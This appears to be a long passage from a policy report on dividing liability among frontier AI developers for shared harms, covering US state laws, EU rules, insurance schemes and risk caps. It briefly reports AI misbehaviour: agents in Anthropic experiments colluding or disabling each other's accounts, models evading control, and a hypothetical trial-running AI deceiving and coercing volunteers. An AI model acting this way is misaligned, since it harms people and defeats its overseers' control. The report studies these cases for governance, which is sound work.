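| 1977 | ExxonMobil's first reported accurate projection of warming | $3.3 trillion |
| 1990 | Scientific consensus around this time | $2.5 trillion |

The choice between these dates depends on what a company owes for harm it could not have foreseen, so climate models can't settle it. AI developers would find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, because they already publish safety frameworks about the severe risks of their own models.

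### How AI differs

| | Carbon | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A tonne of CO2, which has nearly the same effect whoever emits it | None for catastrophic risk |
| Record | Company production figures, some from the 19th century | A few years of incomplete figures |
| Model of effects | Physical models that scientists can check against past warming | No tested model of how a catastrophe would happen |
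| Harm so far | Hundreds of recorded heatwaves | No catastrophe |
| Contributors | Many, with no company above 4% in Heede's accounts | A few developers with large shares |

The physical models are probably the hardest advantage to replace. Callahan and Mankin's simulations produced average warming of 1.05 °C in the 2010s, close to the IPCC's best estimate of 1.07 °C for human-caused warming. This agreement is a reason to trust the same model's simulation of a world without Chevron. An AI researcher could similarly simulate the AI industry without one developer, but has no past catastrophe to check the simulation against.

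A tonne of CO2 also causes nearly the same warming whether or not another company emitted a tonne first, whereas AI developers in a race react to one another's releases.

Only the last row of the table favours attribution in AI. RWE could argue that its 0.38% share was too small to matter, but there are so few frontier developers that none of the leading companies could plausibly say the same.

The Hamm court required an imminent danger, which would still be a serious obstacle to suing before a catastrophe. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, the average estimate for competitive dynamics was 16.6%, far above the 1% that was too low for Lliuya to win. But the 1% came from specialists who had studied one lake and one house, so a judge would have good reason to treat a survey of beliefs about the whole world as weaker evidence.

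### Could compute or agents be the unit?

Heede multiplied the amount of fuel by its carbon content. The equivalent for AI would be the amount of AI multiplied by its danger per unit. The amount is easier to estimate, since one could work out a developer's computing power from its chips and electricity use. But one developer might use that power to forecast the weather and another to train agents that find flaws in software. If blame were assigned by computing power alone, the power a developer used for safety tests would also raise its share.

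CO2 emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, so it makes sense to add it to this year's emissions. Adding up all the computing power a developer has ever used is harder to justify, because a model it has withdrawn may no longer pose any danger, unless rivals copied the model or learned from it. A regulator would have to decide which old training runs still count.

Hours of work by deployed agents are closer to the harm, but some hours are much more dangerous than others, and this variation is even greater than for the previous measure. Suppose developer A's agents work 900,000 hours and developer B's work 100,000. A's share of the hours is 90%, but if an hour of B's agents is 20 times as likely to cause a serious accident, A's share of the expected accidents is only 31%. The carbon content of coal varies by a factor of about two, from about 33% in lignite to 72% in anthracite, and a laboratory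 can measure it. AI models can differ far more in how dangerous they are, even within one company, as Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks showed.

An agent's danger also depends on its permissions and on the other agents it interacts with. For example, Developer C's agents in the joint-failure case have no single danger per hour that a laboratory could measure.

Even carbon accounting has to convert other gases into equivalent amounts of CO2. Heede counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of CO2 over a century, and the IPCC has since raised the figure for fossil methane to about 30. Physicists can at least calculate this conversion, but nobody knows how to do the same for AI risk, such as how many customer-service agents are as dangerous as one agent that controls part of a power grid.

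A separate unit for each hazard is more realistic. If agents from several developers overload a payment network, investigators can count requests per second and replay the traffic without one developer's agents. Near the network's limit, each developer's measured contribution would depend on the order in which investigators removed the developers, as it does for heatwaves, so they would have to average over different orders. For a race between developers, investigators would have no such quantity to count, because the danger comes from decisions about how long to test a model and when to release it.

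## Do AI laws cover harm that arises across several developers?

AI laws impose duties before a disaster, whereas courts usually act afterwards. California's law on catastrophic AI risk took effect in January 2026, those of New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027, and the EU has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Each developer's framework covers its own models, so whether the laws cover harm from interactions between different developers' models depends mainly on how the laws define the risks each developer must consider.

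### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that meets four conditions:

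- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

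The first condition could cover shared harm, because the law doesn't define "materially contribute" and the phrase doesn't seem to require that the developer be the only cause, or that the harm would not have happened without it. In the joint-failure case, removing Developer C would cut the risk from 10% to 6%, which a court could well consider material. The fourth condition also refers to "a frontier model", not the developer's own, so read literally it could cover C if C's model passed on the errors that led A's model to attack something. However, a court might interpret the law as referring to the same model throughout.

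SB 53 also addresses harm that a model causes together with other software, which it excludes only if the model did not materially contribute. A developer therefore can't escape the definition just because another company's program was involved, and that program could presumably be another developer's model.

Under another exclusion in California's law, a developer may disregard the risk from information that its model provides if the public can find substantially similar information in "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook or website. This bears on the companies' own marginal-risk clauses, because a developer cannot use the exclusion by arguing that a rival's chatbot already creates the same risk.

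The other conditions are much narrower. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of the bill, which covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A race in which developers repeatedly cut their testing could perhaps be a course of conduct, but it is hard to call an incident. The list of things the model must do also leaves out many accidents. Murder and theft normally require intent, and two agents that overload a network by repeating the same request too often have not clearly attacked it.

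The duties concern each company separately. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it assesses whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to test its agents together with a rival's or estimate the risk from the industry as a whole. The legislature's findings say that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but this doesn't create a legal duty. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to only three of the law's definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

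The law also doesn't forbid a developer from lowering its safeguards because a rival has done so. The developer must comply with its own framework and publish any material change to it, with a justification, within 30 days. If the framework contains a marginal-risk clause, a developer that relaxes a safeguard under that clause is still complying with the framework.

### New York and Illinois

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That would have made shared harm harder to cover, since a developer whose model is dangerous only in combination with others could argue that no particular harm was probable. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's, according to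 Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, and the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk are now virtually identical, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The laws differ more in how they check on developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the reporting deadlines, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped outside audits from its final text.

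| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so its staff will be familiar with how firms that are individually sound can be dangerous together. It could perhaps use its powers to ask every developer the same questions about shared suppliers or customers, though the Act doesn't require this.

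The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. Companies that train a model together could therefore count as one developer. Rivals in a race don't act in concert, for much the same reason that the courts' doctrine of that name doesn't fit them. The bill also doesn't count a loss in the value of equity as property damage, so falling share prices in a repeat of the 2010 flash crash would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

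The bill requires each large developer to pay its "pro rata share" of what it costs the state to administer the law, but doesn't say whether the shares are equal or proportional to something such as revenue. It has no similar rule for the cost of a catastrophe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.1% of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic, and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties are for failing to publish, report, arrange an audit or follow the framework. Victims can't sue under the bill, but they keep whatever rights they have under other law.

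### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require harm to come from a single incident. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so whether the rules cover it depends partly on what rivals' models can do.

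A provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may stem from it, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

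The Code is more explicit about interaction than the American laws. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's interactions with other AI systems and its tendency to collude with them, as well as miscoordination or conflict between them. Collusion, miscoordination and conflict are the three failures that Hammond and colleagues described and that Anthropic produced in its experiments. The Code doesn't limit "other" systems to the provider's own, so a signatory should consider what its agents might do when they interact with a rival's agents. But the Code doesn't require the rival to make its agents available for testing.

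The Code also lets a provider skip some steps, such as independent outside evaluation, if its new model is similarly safe to a reference model or safer. The reference model must have gone through the Code's own assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. There must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable, and the provider must know enough about how it works, which is usually true only of the provider's own models. A reckless competitor's model would fail these conditions, so this rule is closer to the GAMAB principle for European transport than to the clauses in companies' safety frameworks.

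A provider doesn't have to consider how rivals will respond to its release. The Code's closest requirement is to tell the Commission's AI Office about discoveries that could change the wider risk, such as a much more efficient model design. That would cover part of the indirect contribution that Anthropic found hard to quantify, but not the investment a release attracts or the pressure it puts on rivals to hurry. Unlike any one provider, the AI Office receives reports from many companies and can compare them. If it finds a problem, the Commission can require a provider to reduce the risk or withdraw a model, but it must make its case against each provider separately.

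### The EU's new product liability rules

Compensation in the EU falls mainly under other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based programs, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for the harm that defective products cause. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law.

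A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products connected to it. A developer therefore can't defend an agent just by showing that it works safely alone. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a company's liability doesn't fall because someone else's act contributed to the damage. If an agent is defective because its underlying model is defective, both the software company that built the agent and the model's developer can be liable.

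The Directive also makes proof easier. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

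The Directive has significant limits. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work at all. A bank whose payment system fails and a worker who loses only income both have to rely on other law. In many member states, a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The Directive also leaves the definition of causation to national courts, so it doesn't settle the any-one-suffices case.

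The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made claims based on carelessness easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### A race, a cascade and a slow decline

Suppose developers A and B each shorten their safety testing from six weeks to two because the other is about to release a model. Under the American laws, A has violated its duties if its framework promised six weeks, unless it first changed the framework and published its reasons. California also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", but that consensus could fall to two weeks. EU law is stronger, because A must still show that its model's risks are acceptable after the shorter testing. But neither developer has to account for the pressure it puts on the other. If A's model later injures someone, the victim can sue A under the Product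 Liability Directive but would have no claim against B for having made A hurry.

In the second scenario, hospitals use agents from A and B to request ambulances, and C's agents pass the requests on. During a storm, the agents flood the dispatch system, and 60 people die because help comes too late. Although this is more than 50 deaths in a single incident and all three models arguably contributed, it may not count as a catastrophic risk in California, New York or Illinois, because no model helped with a weapon, attacked anyone or evaded control. The answer would probably change if the agents had disabled one another's accounts, as Anthropic's translating agents did.

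The developers may have to report the deaths anyway. The California and Illinois texts also require a report when loss of control of a frontier model causes even one death or injury, although neither defines loss of control. California gives the developer 15 days from when it discovers the incident, and Illinois gives it 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. So a company isn't late if it hasn't yet recognised its own agents, as OpenAI hadn't for several days after the Hugging Face break-in. In both states the report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, but it doesn't have to name other developers whose models were involved. Officials who received three reports could match them, but the public might never learn of the connection, because the reports are exempt from public-records laws and the annual summaries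 are anonymous.

European law fits this scenario best. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads indirectly to a death or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, so the providers would have a reportable incident without having to decide whether a model had attacked anyone. The families could sue all three developers under the Product Liability Directive and would not have to prove each one's share. They would still have to prove that each model was defective, using the presumptions if necessary. A could reply that its agent made ordinary requests and that the dispatch system should have limited them. A court would then have to decide how much a developer should have foreseen about its rivals' agents.

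In the third scenario, companies gradually replace workers with models from five developers until many people can't afford basic needs and governments no longer depend on their taxes. The American definitions don't cover this, because it involves no single incident, damaged property or forbidden conduct. The Product Liability Directive doesn't either, because the software works as intended and the directive doesn't cover lost income alone. The EU's definition of systemic risk might, because it includes harm to society as a whole, and the Code gives economic security and concentration of power as examples of risks to consider. However, each provider assesses only the risk from its own model and could honestly conclude that this model would not cause the decline. The Act sets no limit on the combined risk from all five models.

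### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. The House referred the original FRONTIER Act to committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

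The SAFE AI Act is the one that would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help in the ambulance scenario, where nobody intended the flood, but Hashim and colleagues describe no rule for dividing the loss when several developers' models act together. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a separate proposal from Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

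The SAFE AI Act would also come closest to regulating the race. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If the center set the same bounds for every developer, it could slow all of them without working out how much each contributes to the race. The act would also place government evaluators inside the companies, and evaluators who worked at several companies could notice if all of them were cutting the same tests.

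In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff similarly says that the industry faces "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to work. His bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would see every advanced model before release, but if it judged each one separately, it could still approve several whose agents are dangerous together. Requiring approval only before release also wouldn't stop developers from racing to build models for their own use.

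Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

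## Who should pay for or prevent harm when shares cannot be measured?

A court can hold a developer liable for a catastrophe, but it can't make the company pay more than it owns. A company that can't pay the damages it owes is judgment-proof. Its victims aren't fully compensated, and it has less reason to take precautions. Suppose a developer owns $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A safety measure that halves this chance saves the public $5 billion on average, but saves the company only $250 million, because it can't lose more than $50 billion. If the measure costs $1 billion, the company has no financial reason to adopt it, even though it would save the public five times that amount.

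Insurance would help only with losses up to a certain size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion in damages as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

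### Making rivals cover the rest

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from inputs such as computing power, revenue from AI products and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training).

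Suppose developer A causes $500 billion of damage and can pay $100 billion. Friedman doesn't specify weights, so this invented example simply averages the three inputs:

| Developer | Share of compute | Share of parameters | Share of revenue | Average | Pays toward the remaining $400bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% | $200bn |
| C | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% | $120bn |
| D | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | $80bn |

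If B owns only $150 billion, another $50 billion goes unpaid. The victims could bear that loss, or C and D could divide it, so that C would pay $150 billion in total and D $100 billion. Even the whole industry can be judgment-proof. If C and D own $200 billion each, the four developers together own $650 billion, about 4% of the estimated cost of COVID-19.

The scheme is also meant to prevent catastrophes by giving developers a reason to watch each other. If A has a 1% chance a year of causing this disaster and the others can pay their shares, B's expected loss from A is $2 billion a year. A safety tool that cut A's risk by a tenth would save B $200 million a year, C $120 million and D $80 million. If the tool cost $300 million a year, none of the three would pay for it alone, but together they would gain $100 million a year by giving it to A.

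Friedman expects developers to make agreements of this kind, and to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits. They might also insure each other through a mutual fund, as many large American law firms do, with better coverage for members that meet higher standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help competing AI companies cooperate on safety: trust, shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, little to gain from not reciprocating, and shared losses if everyone defects. Friedman's scheme would mainly increase the shared losses. It would do less to reduce the advantage of being first, which could still be worth more to a company than the expected bill.

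A bigger weakness is that the formula uses compute, parameters and revenue, which measure size, although Friedman wants safer companies to pay less. A developer that made its models twice as safe but stayed the same size would owe as much as before. Friedman also criticises safety rules with a fixed parameter threshold, because new designs may reach dangerous capabilities at smaller scales. The same criticism applies to using parameters in the formula. His shorter article, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only compute and revenue. Indicators like those in the Basel scores for banks would give a fuller picture, but they also leave out how careful a company is.

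### Moral hazard, and a missing defendant

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the loss. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has paid everything it has. Company A would still lose all of its $100 billion, so it would have no more reason to be careless than it has now.

But Friedman is not sure that bankruptcy is the right trigger for AI. The company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy its technology and hire its staff. If rivals instead started paying once A had paid $50 billion, A's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million a year. To restore some of A's incentive to be careful, Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that A must repay, or denying A government grants. He also points out that a judgment-proof company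 already takes risks whose losses fall on the public. If its rivals had to pay instead, they would have a reason to press it to be more careful. This is a good argument if rivals can find out what the company is doing and influence it, but developers know little about each other's safeguards.

The scheme also depends on a court finding at least one company liable. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely do so, developers will have little reason to fear the additional bill. In the joint-failure case, a court could hold A and B liable for the clash between their agents if both had been careless. C and other developers would then cover any shortfall. If any one of three models would have caused the disaster on its own, the victims would first need an exception to the but-for test. If a race led every developer to shorten its testing, or many lawful decisions slowly weakened society, there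 might be no liable company, and then no developer would owe anything.

Liability could instead be triggered by the event itself. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict but limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which lawmakers might define by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the people and infrastructure affected. This would remove the dispute about fault. However, liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer of the frontier model and not, for example, the company that deployed it. If models from several developers were involved, the law would still need a rule for deciding which developer is liable.

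### Insurers, banks and nuclear plants

Firms in several industries already pay for each other's failures. When an American insurer becomes insolvent, guaranty funds in the affected states pay many of its customers' claims with money from other insurers. Banks pay premiums to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors when a bank fails. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes nuclear companies share the cost of a severe accident at any of their plants.

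| | When firms pay | What determines a firm's share | Limit on its payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranty funds | Usually after an insurer fails | The premiums it collects | 1–2% of those premiums a year in many states |
| Deposit insurance | Regularly, in advance | Its size and a risk rating | A maximum rate, now 32 cents per $100 for established small banks |
| Price-Anderson pool | After an accident that costs more than $500m | Its number of reactors | About $158m per reactor, plus up to 5% |

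Friedman models his scheme on guaranty funds, but these are a poor example of charging by risk, because a careful insurer pays as much as a reckless one that collects the same premiums. Insurers can also recover much of the money. NAIC's *Property and Casualty Guaranty Association Laws* (2024), a comparison by the association of state insurance regulators, shows that Arizona lets an insurer subtract 20% of its payments from its taxes each year for five years. Taxpayers therefore bear the cost, and the insurer has little reason to watch its competitors. The annual limits on payments would also be too low for AI. If developers with combined revenue of $100 billion paid at most 2% of it a year, they would need 200 years to cover the $400 billion in the example. New York sets no such limit and collects money before an insurer fails, according to the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds.

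The FDIC comes closer to charging for risk. According to Summers, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, an established small bank pays between 5 and 32 cents a year for every $100 on which the FDIC charges it, depending on its finances and its supervisors' ratings. The riskiest banks pay more than six times the rate of the safest. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed a range of 3 to 30 cents. Its examiners can inspect banks' accounts and learn from hundreds of past failures, but an AI regulator would have to rate developers with no past catastrophes to learn from.

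Deposit insurance also works with a small fund because few banks usually fail at once. Foster (2026) reports in *FDIC says insured banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter* that, at the end of September 2026, the fund held $1.50 for every $100 of insured deposits and the FDIC was tracking 4,205 institutions. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one failure could empty their fund. An AI fund would also grow during quiet years, and developers would then ask for lower fees, as banks do. The proposed fee cuts make sense for the FDIC because its reserves exceed the legal minimum. But for AI, several years without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about whether the danger was growing.

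A smaller part of the FDIC's proposal is easier to copy. It would give a discount to large banks that share information to help the agency manage and sell them if they fail (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). AI developers could similarly pay less if they kept logs that let investigators trace interactions between different companies' agents.

The nuclear pool is the most similar to Friedman's scheme, because companies pay only after a disaster elsewhere in the industry. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors pay equal amounts per reactor, up to about $15 billion in total. An additional charge of up to 5% can bring the available money to just over $16 billion. If that is not enough, Congress must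 decide whether to provide more.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) recounts that Congress limited liability because many people thought nobody would build commercial nuclear plants otherwise. Critics consider the limit an unjustified subsidy. Supporters answer that victims can rely on the money and may receive it faster than through the courts, according to the same report. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident supports the point about speed, since insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses while the emergency was under way. But insurers paid about $71 million in total, well within the private insurance, so the accident did not test the shared pool.

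The prospect of paying for one another's accidents was apparently not enough to make nuclear companies watch each other. Congress created their shared pool in 1975, but they did not set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and compares their performance, until 1979. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), emphasises their fear that another accident anywhere would discredit them all. AI developers might have a similar fear after a serious accident, but they would have to act before the first catastrophe.

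It is also usually obvious which nuclear plant has had an accident, so the pool needs a rule for splitting the bill but no way to work out how much each plant contributed to the accident.

### Payment before a catastrophe

A developer can also pay for a risk before any harm occurs. Trout (2024) proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program in which developers would have to pay a fee for every training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on effective compute, which adjusts computing power for improvements in training methods. Independent experts would compete to forecast disasters, and a government agency would use their forecasts to estimate the costs. Nobody would have to identify a liable company before collecting the money, which is a major advantage for interaction-driven harm. But a fee per training run would miss much of the danger that depends on how many agents a developer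 deploys and whose agents they interact with.

Compensation can also work without a finding of blame. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes a fund proposed by the scholar Pearl to compensate people injured by autonomous vehicles. Taxes on vehicle sales would pay for it, and victims who accepted compensation would give up their right to sue. Manufacturers that took part would have to share data and join programs to improve their designs. A fund without such conditions would compensate victims but would not make future accidents less likely.

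The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would instead have courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in small cases that reveal a risk of uninsurable harm. He means harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for, including human extinction, after which nobody could sue. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with Weil, calls this his most provocative proposal. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. The victims' injuries are small enough to compensate, but the system has shown a kind of misalignment that might have been catastrophic elsewhere.

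Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If smaller failures with the same cause happen once every ten years on average, a court can make the developer bear that expected loss by adding $1 billion to the damages for each one. The developer then has a reason to fix the problem even though it could never pay for the catastrophe.

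American law makes such awards difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If the smaller failure had cost its victims $10 million, the additional $1 billion would be 100 times the ordinary damages.

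Interaction-driven harm also makes punitive damages hard to set. Suppose agents from A and B clash and disable a hospital's booking system, revealing a risk with an expected cost of $100 million a year that either developer could eliminate for $70 million. If the court divides the damages equally, each developer saves only $50 million a year by eliminating the risk, so neither has a reason to do it alone. If each must pay the full amount, both have enough reason to act, but together they pay twice the expected loss. The court also can't award punitive damages until a small failure occurs, which might not happen before the catastrophe in a race, or at all in gradual disempowerment.

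### Duties for whoever can prevent the harm

All these schemes require somebody to estimate a risk and divide the cost. Another view is that whoever can best prevent a harm should have a duty to prevent it, however much or little they contributed to it. A lifeguard, for example, has a duty to help a drowning child even if the lifeguard did nothing to cause the danger.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a related view in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), using clothing made in sweatshops as her main example. Shoppers, brands and factory owners all take part in the system that produces the bad working conditions, although few of them intend this and nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular shopper. Under Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes to such a system shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each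 should do depends on their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise.

By these criteria, frontier developers would have heavy duties, because they have power over the pace of AI development, profit from that development, and already belong to an industry body. A developer could not refuse to help by showing that its last-in contribution was zero. Young's model still requires that a developer participate in the harmful process, but it does not require calculating the developer's percentage share of the harm.

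The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to Young's book that Young focuses too much on the future. She argues that people who fail to carry out a responsibility for years surely deserve blame, and that without blame they might keep postponing it. Young's view also has the awkward result that victims can have duties, because they have the strongest interest in change.

Nancy Leveson, an expert on engineering safety, reaches a similar conclusion from studying accidents. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues that accidents can happen even if no component fails. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because its software mistook a signal from the unfolding landing legs for touchdown and shut down the engines. The legs and the software each worked as specified. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, which means listing the conditions the whole system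 must satisfy, identifying who can enforce each one, and checking whether they have the authority and information to do so.

Applied to agents that flood an ambulance service with requests, the analysis would go roughly like this:

1. The condition is that requests must never exceed what the dispatch system can handle.
2. The system's operator can limit requests, the hospitals can limit how often their agents ask, and the developers can train the agents to wait.
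3. The operator can see the total, while each hospital and developer sees only its own traffic. The operator should therefore set the limit and warn the others when traffic approaches it.

This method gives everyone something to do without calculating anyone's share of the deaths. It works less well for a race between developers, because nobody has authority over all of them unless a government takes that role. Leveson also thinks that looking for someone to blame hinders learning from accidents. That may be right for an engineer, but a court would still need another way to decide who should compensate the families.

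An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University applies similar ideas to AI policy. It argues that people may not suffer less harm even if every company reduces the hazards of its own component, because harm comes from interactions among technology, organisations and social conditions. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other failing infrastructure, as well as the broken levee, had contributed to the high death toll.

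The essay recommends that companies and agencies that deploy AI assess the risks of their particular uses, and not systemic risks. This division makes sense because a hospital knows which patients depend on its booking system, but it can't predict how thousands of other organisations' agents will behave. Every hospital could find its own use acceptable even though the combined traffic was not, so somebody else must assess the total. The essay doesn't leave that task to developers either, because some risks arise from interactions that no single developer or deployer can see. It recommends that policymakers map the whole system and bring in independent experts.

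### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, because most questions were only for people with relevant knowledge.

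Each responsibility rating combined how much an actor should take the lead in addressing a risk, how well its skills and resources equip it to do so, and how much it causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, such as governments and regulators, near the top of the five-point responsibility scale for nearly all the risks. AI users and the wider public, whom the experts considered the most vulnerable, mostly had median scores of 2 or 3. The companies that supply computing power and data also scored comparatively low.

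These ratings can't measure causation, because a government that has trained no models can score as high as the companies that trained them. Governments score high because they have the obligation and power to regulate. One participant thought governance actors had even more responsibility than private companies because protecting the public is ultimately their job. If a court treated such ratings as shares of the damage, it could make taxpayers pay as much as the developers.

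Asking more experts would not solve this either. Saeri and colleagues observe that disagreement about who is vulnerable is mostly about facts, while disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. For example, experts may disagree about whether infrastructure companies should be held responsible for harm from interacting agents because they disagree about how much distant causes should count. Seeing each other's answers may also lead experts to agree more without making them more accurate.

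The survey is still fairly strong evidence that experts think duties should lie with both developers and governments, though 79% of the participants were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues warn that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", in which many parties are responsible and none acts. A joint duty therefore needs someone to coordinate it and enforce each party's part.

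### A limit on the industry's total risk

A government could set a limit on the risk from all developers together and divide it among them. If L is the limit and rᵢ is the risk that developer i may create, the rule is:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ L

Aircraft certification uses similar reasoning. Regulators aimed for about one catastrophic accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they allowed each a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. But aircraft makers have decades of data on failures, and one company is responsible for making all the systems work together.

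Suppose a government limits the chance of an AI catastrophe to 0.1% a year and divides it into 100 permits, each for a chance of one in 100,000. It could give every developer the same number, allocate permits by computing power, or auction them:

| Developer | Share of compute | Equal shares | Shares by size | A possible auction result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 30% | 25 | 30 | 30 |
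| C | 15% | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| D | 5% | 25 | 5 | 10 |

Equal shares of permits favour small developers, but a company could get more by splitting in two. Shares based on size cause less disruption at first, but they reward the companies that have already grown most, and if developers know the reference date in advance, they will hurry to expand before it. In an auction, developers pay for the risk they create, and the government could use the money to compensate victims, but the richest company could buy most of the permits and shut out its competitors.

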